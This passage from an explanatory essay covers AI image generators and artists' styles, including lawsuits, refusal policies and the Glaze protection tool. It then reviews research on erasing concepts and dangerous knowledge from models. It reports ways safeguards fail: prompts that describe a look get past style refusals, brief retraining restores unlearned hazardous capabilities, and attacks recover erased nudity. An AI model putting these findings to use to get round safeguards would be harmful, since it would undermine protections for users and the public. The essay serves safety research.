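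The evidence about training has a similar problem. EVOX's style almost always appears with cars, as Antoine Blanchard's does with Paris streets, so a generator may never have learned EVOX's style separately from cars. Other photographers also use plain white backgrounds, and the model could have learned part of the look from them.

A copyright claim can fail when the likeness to a particular work is too weak. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of basing AI-generated covers for Sandra Brown's novels on his copyrighted art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist hadn't shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers.

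Content can be much easier to protect than style. Grant reports that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros are suing Midjourney over pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. A picture of Bart Simpson in Rembrandt's style would change the style but keep the character, which the studios own. Midjourney says that its training was fair use. It wants to know how the studios themselves use AI, because evidence that they also train on other people's work would suggest that the industry considers the practice fair.

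### Studio Ghibli and refusals to imitate living artists

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users quickly filled social media with family photographs and news pictures redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one of them his profile picture. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that ChatGPT refuses to copy the styles of individual living artists but allows "broader studio styles".

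That distinction is hard to apply to Studio Ghibli, because its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive and directed many of its best-known films. A request that names Miyazaki and one that names the studio could call for nearly the same picture, but the policy treats them differently because it is based on whom the user names. Copyright law can't supply a definition of "studio style" either. A drawing of Totoro, the studio's best-known character, could infringe copyright, while a drawing of someone's own dog in the same soft colours probably wouldn't.

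Refusals of this kind predate the Ghibli pictures. In July 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office noted that OpenAI had designed its earlier generator, DALL·E 3, to decline requests for the style of a living artist. Microsoft let living artists ask it to limit Copilot pictures associated with their names. By contrast, according to the plaintiffs in *Andersen*, Midjourney's chief executive promoted the list of 4,700 artists.

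Refusing prompts that name an artist doesn't change the model's ability to imitate that artist, and users can try to get around the refusal by describing the look instead. Refusals also work only when people use the company's own service.

### Does an artist have a style that others can recognise?

A claim about imitation is stronger if the artist can show that the style is distinctive and that a generator reproduces it. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues developed ArtSavant to test both (*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2024). The tool compares an artist's works with those of 372 artists from WikiArt.

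ArtSavant judges sets of pictures because any single picture may be atypical of its artist. One of its two methods classifies each picture separately and then combines the results as votes. If it attributes 40 of 100 pictures to the right artist and scatters the other 60 among dozens of people, the right artist still gets the most votes. The other method, TagMatch, labels pictures with elements of style and looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work but not in other artists'. TagMatch is easier to interpret, and a judge or jury could check its labels against the pictures. It might also help artists answer Midjourney's objection in *Andersen* that the plaintiffs hadn't identified the concrete elements of their trade dress.

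The researchers then applied the tool to pictures from three popular generators. Simple prompts put only about 20 per cent of the artists at risk of having their styles copied. This suggests that imitation is a serious problem for some artists, but that a generator can't always reproduce an artist's style just because it recognises their name.

The figure doesn't measure how many artists have a legal claim. A combination of elements that is unique among 372 artists might not be unique among thousands. The tool may also recognise some artists partly by what they paint, as CSD seems to do. Samuelson would probably consider the styles it finds too abstract for copyright, since it identifies a style only across many works.

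### Glaze: protecting the picture instead of changing the model

Artists can also try to make their pictures harder to learn from. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) introduced Glaze, a tool that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online, so that a model trained on the picture learns a different style.

Glaze first uses style transfer to repaint the artist's picture $x$ in an unrelated style, giving $T(x)$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the original resemble the repainted version to an image encoder $\Phi$:

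$$\min_\delta\;\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(T(x))\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)<p.$$

The limit $p$ keeps the visible change small. If an artist draws in charcoal and the target is a Cubist oil painting, people should still see a charcoal drawing, but the encoder's description of it moves towards Cubism. A model trained on that description may then produce a more Cubist image when a user asks for the artist's style.

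Glaze's developers found that it disrupted imitation in most of their tests. But Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that readily available methods can overcome such protections. Artists can't strengthen the protection on a copy that someone has already downloaded, and Glaze doesn't protect pictures that AI developers collected before it was applied. It may discourage casual imitation, but it isn't guaranteed to stop a determined person.

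### Does any claim depend on style being separable?

None of these claims requires a style to have its own layer, direction or feature inside the model, but some depend on separability in use, meaning how well the generator can apply the style to new pictures.

| Argument | What the claimant has to show | Does separability matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | the developer copied protected works, and fair use doesn't excuse it | no |
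| The model is a copy | the model contains protected expression from particular works | not directly |
| Infringing pictures | an output is substantially similar to a protected work | not directly |
| Trade dress or false endorsement | buyers are likely to mistake who made or endorsed the pictures | in use, to some extent |
| Harm to the artist's market | training enabled pictures that compete with the artist's work | in use |

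Evidence about a model's internal representations could still help either side. Showing that the model represents a painter's style separately from any particular painting would support the developer's argument that it learned only an unprotected idea. If the painter's name also leads the model to reproduce compositions from particular paintings, the artist has a stronger argument that it learned protected expression.

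For a remedy, the two sides would benefit from the opposite evidence. An artist who wants a court to order a style's removal would want to show that engineers can remove it cleanly, while a developer would want to show that removal damages everything else. Neither side would necessarily be contradicting itself, because removal can succeed even if the model has no separate representation of the style.

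The artists in *Andersen* want to represent a class that would seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. US copyright law lets courts grant injunctions to prevent infringement, and it also lets them order infringing copies destroyed. A court could in principle order a company to stop distributing a model if it found that the model was an infringing copy. An order to remove a style would be harder to justify under copyright law, because it would also prevent pictures that don't infringe anyone's copyright.

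The Lanham Act claims could lead to a narrower order. A court might tell Midjourney to stop advertising artists' names, or perhaps to stop accepting some of them in prompts. Midjourney runs its own service, so it could comply without changing its model. Stability AI could stop offering a model for download, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

If a court did order a company to erase a style from a model, the court would have to decide what counts as compliance. A low CSD score with ordinary prompts would be easy to check, but users might still be able to recover the style. A stricter order could harm artists who aren't involved in the case, since every method tested on EraseBench made similar artists' styles harder to recognise. For example, Rutkowski's lawsuit might cause a generator to lose another fantasy painter's style, even if that painter was happy for people to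 generate images in it.

The parties to a dispute could agree to more than a court would order. For example, a company could settle by leaving an artist's pictures out of its next model's training data and refusing prompts that name the artist, even if nobody had established that the artist owns the style.

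## What does this say about editing concepts out of models for safety?

Many developers want to remove things more dangerous than a painter's style from models, such as the ability to make sexual pictures, knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a tendency to deceive. Ideally, they would find the concept inside the model, remove it and keep everything else. In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) ask whether researchers can isolate single concepts in an image generator and "surgically manipulate" only those. Success would matter most for models with public weights. Gong and colleagues point out that anyone who runs such a model can bypass a separate filter on its pictures, whereas a change to the weights stays in every copy.

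Research on style gives three reasons to doubt that editing concepts out of models will make them safe. Removing a concept cleanly seems to require that it be stored in a small part of the network, and a style is spread over much of it. A model may be able to rebuild a lost ability from parts that remain for other purposes. And nobody can verify a removal more precisely than they can measure the concept. Most papers on artists' styles don't discuss weapons or deception, so applying their results to those concepts is an extrapolation that needs checking against safety research.

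### Removing nudity from image generators

Researchers usually test concept removal on nudity. They often generate pictures from I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and count how many of the pictures contain nudity.

Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To suppress nudity, they change the encoder's activity $x$ for each prompt to

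$$x_{\text{new}}=x+W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{Enc}(x_C)\big).$$

Here $x_C$ is the activity for a list of words such as "naked" and "topless", and $\text{Enc}$ turns it into 3,072 features, of which at most 32 are active. A negative $\lambda$ subtracts those features from the prompt. The share of I2P pictures with nudity fell from 17.8 to 0.36 per cent, while the CLIP score for everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. But the team had trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts, so a separate set of prompts designed to get past safeguards is a fairer test. On those prompts, the rate fell from 95.7 to 6.0 per cent. As with SAeUron, anyone who has the weights can skip this step.

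Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, change the weights instead. They took 109 pictures containing nudity and used an image editor to add clothes, leaving the person, pose and scene alone. During training, they add noise to the original picture's latent, $z_{\text{nude}}$, and teach the model to denoise it into the clothed version:

$$z_t=\alpha_t z_{\text{nude}}+\sigma_t\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{clothed}}}{\sigma_t}.$$

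Suppose one number in the latent is 2 in the original and 1 in the clothed version, with $\alpha_t=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The noisy value is $1.6+0.3=1.9$. The model learns to predict noise of $(1.9-0.8)/0.6\approx1.83$ instead of 0.5, and removing that noise gives 1, the clothed value. The team trains the model on this target with both the original prompt and an empty one. Another term keeps its predictions for the clothed pictures close to those of the unedited model.

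The researchers compared the result with earlier methods using ordinary prompts and TINA+, their own test of whether a concept can be recovered without any text.

| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts (%) | Nudity, TINA+ (%) | FID, everyday scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.6 | 42.4 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2.5 | 39.0 | 13.6 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 41.5 | 14.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 47.5 | 31.1 |
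| STEREO | 0.0 | 47.5 | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 |

All the earlier methods in the table stopped all or nearly all nudity from ordinary prompts, yet TINA+ recovered it from the edited models about as often as from the unedited one. VisualErase also resisted TINA+, though it slightly reduced picture quality. This is the strongest evidence so far that erasure can change more than how a model responds to the words in a prompt.

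But it doesn't show that the concept is gone. Xiang and colleagues tried seven attacks, none of which involved training the model further. In an earlier experiment, further training on only pictures of a dog brought guns back. The edited model also sometimes produced a blur over the body instead of clothes, so it may still represent what belongs under the blur.

### Does a clean removal need a compact target?

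Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAPE, argue that artists' styles are poor targets for erasure because they are spread out. By their own measure, though, styles were only slightly more dispersed than objects. If they are right about the reason, abstract safety concepts could be even harder to erase.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. They suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it depends on a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. They tested an existing method that edits only the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, where Basu and colleagues had located both styles and objects. On UnlearnCanvas, this edit removed 96.4 per cent of a targeted style and kept 93.9 per cent of the other styles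 recognisable.

The same method worked less well on nudity. On a subset of I2P, it reduced the nudity rate from 24.8 to 7.1 per cent, but the CLIP score for everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A stronger version, which pushed that layer's activity in random directions, reduced nudity to 0.75 per cent but lowered the CLIP score to 0.187. Lee and colleagues explain that early layers hold features that many concepts share, so disrupting them damages unrelated prompts.

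Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block of the encoder, but it chooses those changes by their effect on the final block, where the separate words have combined into a meaning. This lowered the rate on I2P from 17.8 to 0.66 per cent, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.306. A small edit can therefore suppress an abstract concept if the training target is well chosen, which weakens the argument that a concept must be compact to be suppressed.

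Choosing the target is harder for nudity than for a style. "Van Gogh" can become "painting", but nudity has no obvious replacement. Lee and colleagues had to construct one by subtracting the difference between phrases such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". *Empty SPACE* (2026), which introduces another erasure method, used the same targets for every method in its style tests, but found that the best wording for nudity depended on both the generator and the method.

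The same problem is more serious with dangerous knowledge. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing all of that chemistry from a model would be far too broad, but if only the formulas were removed, the model might still be able to derive them.

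*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which it describes as typically localized, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together. On this account, a capability has no natural boundary that an engineer could use to isolate and remove it.

Removing a spread-out concept is still possible. To remove nudity, VisualErase changed the most relevant tenth of the weights outside cross-attention, about 80 million, and the generator still worked. Together, the style and safety results suggest that the more spread out a concept is, the more a developer has to decide what belongs to it, and the more examples they need of what to preserve.

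### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

FLUX seems to assemble watercolour from components such as pastel colours and haze, so deleting the word "watercolour" would leave those components in place. Barez and colleagues make the same argument about language models, where researchers call removal "unlearning" and usually aim it at a body of hazardous text. They warn, based on reasoning rather than measurements, that a model that has unlearned a particular way to make a chemical might reconstruct it from harmless knowledge that it kept.

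Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey. The training data included people's own photographs, some from Disney World, so the model learned from pictures that showed the character indirectly and didn't have to combine unrelated images of mice and red shorts. The case is better evidence that developers overlook sources of a concept in the training data than that models rebuild concepts from scratch.

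A more common failure is that the edit doesn't remove the ability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes tests on a language model treated with RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous topics towards random directions. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so it must have kept the knowledge.

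The survey also reports that some models learn to treat words from the unlearned material as a trigger, and then give bad answers to harmless questions containing those words. This resembles an image generator that has learned to react differently to an artist's name but can still produce the artist's style.

VisualErase compared ways of erasing Van Gogh's style. When the researchers trained the model only with prompts, TINA+ could still recover the style 66 per cent of the time. Training with an empty prompt as well reduced this to zero. When the complete training method could change only the keys and values in cross-attention, TINA+ recovered the style 46 per cent of the time. To make the erasure last, the researchers had to change how the network generates images as well as how it uses the prompt.

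Unlearning in language models is also improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) combines two techniques that act on a model's internal representations, and tests the combination on three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. After attackers retrained the models, those treated with the combination had substantially less of the unlearned knowledge than those treated with the alternatives. These results weaken the claim that relearning will always be easy, but they don't guarantee that a new attack will fail.

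### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The surest way to prevent a model from hiding knowledge is not to train it on that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the total. Another version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

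The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary model on unrelated tests. On one kind of test about biological threats, they did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a trained model's activity on harmful topics.

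This is close to the comparison that research on erased styles lacks, between an edited model and one that never learned the material. It suggests that the weakness comes from editing a finished model, and that a language model of this size doesn't easily work out specialised biology from the other science it has learned.

But the filtered models did well on the questions when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination worked better against most attacks, but no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

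O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and may have more trouble finding good training material. The project that produced their biology documents and test questions reportedly cost over $200,000. Filtering therefore protects better against rare expertise than against an artist's style, which a generator can learn from a few dozen paintings that anyone can download.

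Filtering training data has worked less well for images. Gong and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, on the I2P prompts. A detector found 485 exposed body parts in its images, compared with 646 for version 1.4 and 66 for version 1.4 after their own edit. Version 2.1 is a weak test of filtering, though, because Stability AI had relaxed its filter for that release.

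### How would a developer know that a concept is gone?

Those body-part counts depend on what counts as exposed. The detector, NudeNet, includes feet, bellies and armpits, which make up more than half of the 646 detections for version 1.4. Counting only genitals, buttocks and women's breasts gives a different picture:

| Model | All detected body parts | Genitals, buttocks and women's breasts |
|---|---|---|
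| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 258 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, filtered data | 485 | 151 |
| Version 1.4 after UCE | 186 | 56 |
| Version 1.4 after Gong and colleagues' edit | 66 | 12 |

The order stays the same, but the drop between versions 1.4 and 2.1 grows from 25 to 41 per cent. Gong and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 0.6, while Lee and colleagues set it at 0.45, so their percentages aren't comparable.

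Detectors also make mistakes. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless pictures, so they used a vision-language model instead. When they erased Taylor Swift, a face-recognition program identified her in eight pictures made under attack, but the team looked at all eight and judged that none resembled her. Lee and colleagues found that the comparison between methods depended on how the images were judged. Gong and colleagues' method did about as well as HiRM according to NudeNet, but worse according to a vision-language model.

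Even with a perfect detector, a small test can miss rare failures. In one test on Van Gogh's style, VisualErase had no failures in 50 attempts. If the true failure rate were 6 per cent, a test of that size would still find none about 5 per cent of the time ($0.94^{50}$). Most people could tolerate that failure rate for an artist's style, but a 6 per cent chance of useful advice about a weapon would be far too high.

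A model can score well above chance on a test of facts without knowing them. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of biological knowledge in this field, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. Styles should be harder to test than facts, because experts disagree about what belongs to Romanticism, whereas a question about virology has a right answer.

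A good score still measures what a model knows more than what it can help someone do. Testing the model alone cannot rule out danger. Bogen and colleagues stress that the danger also depends on the user, who may need only one missing detail that looks harmless by itself.

### How far does the comparison with style go?

Hazardous knowledge may be more like a fact than a style. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering worked for biology, but that other researchers had much less success filtering toxic text. Some of those filtered models were easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but may not suit "propensities", such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

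They present this as a hypothesis and don't discuss images. An artist's style seems to fall between their two categories. It is a manner, and a generator can learn parts of it from other artists, but the particular combination comes mainly from one artist's work and imitations of it. If the hypothesis is right, the difficulties of removing a style may be a poor guide to removing a virus's genetic details, but a better guide to removing a habit such as flattery.

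Researchers have begun to look for such habits inside language models. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits. Starting from a written description of a trait, a program gathers responses that show it and responses that don't, then subtracts the average activity of the second group from that of the first:

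$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait while the model runs. Developers can also measure how far the activity $h$ points along $v$ to monitor the trait without changing the model. The book describes follow-up work that made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions and combined them by simple arithmetic.

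Work on style suggests that a trait vector should be tested for whether it stays stable when the content changes. CAPE's developers looked for style directions with this stability, and they acknowledge that style and content still overlap in the network's activity. If the responses in the two groups differ in tone or topic as well as honesty, $v$ will contain those differences too. Suppressing a direction for deception might then also make a model worse at writing villains or recognising a fraud. Barez and colleagues are sceptical for a broader reason. They argue that a model's values are a product of its knowledge and abilities as a whole, so removing targeted pieces can't reliably correct them. No one has tested whether honesty is as hard to separate as style.

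The age and size of the models also limit the comparison. *AEGIS* (2026), which erases nudity, styles and objects, still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 by default, and VisualErase uses the same model. *Z-Erase* (2026) is an exception, removing nudity and violence from Z-Image Turbo, a newer diffusion transformer that processes text and images in a single stream. The language models in these studies have under 10 billion parameters and mostly answer questions. A much more capable model might represent concepts more cleanly, which would make editing easier, or it might be better at working out what had been removed. The experiments on style don't show which effect would be stronger.

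### One safeguard among several

Few researchers claim that editing is enough by itself. Lee and colleagues describe HiRM as a "safety patch" to use alongside other methods. They tested this on FLUX with prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't need access to the model. With HiRM alone, 37.9 per cent of the prompts still produced nudity. The table shows the results of combining it with methods that edit the image network.

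| Method | Alone (%) | With HiRM (%) | Expected if failures were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.1 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The last column is the product of the two failure rates. All three combinations failed less often than that product, and the CLIP score for everyday captions hardly changed. This is a good reply to the objection that each edit is imperfect, since two imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses can stop much more than either one alone. But on another set of adversarial prompts, adding HiRM to Concept Ablation raised the failure rate slightly, from 3.2 to 4.4 per cent. An attacker who knows about both edits could also design prompts to defeat both.

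Bogen and colleagues accept editing on similar terms. They call unlearning one approach among many, and suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results. They also recommend judging the whole system, including filters on inputs and outputs. A filter usually has to recognise what it blocks, so a company that removes a concept from its generator may have to keep it in the filter. When the weights are public, safety depends more on edits and on filtering the training data.

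Removing knowledge from a model can weaken other protections. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost its knowledge of how security flaws work may fail to detect one in the code it writes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that run their own models could limit this problem by training a model without the dangerous material and letting it look the material up only when it is working for a trusted user.
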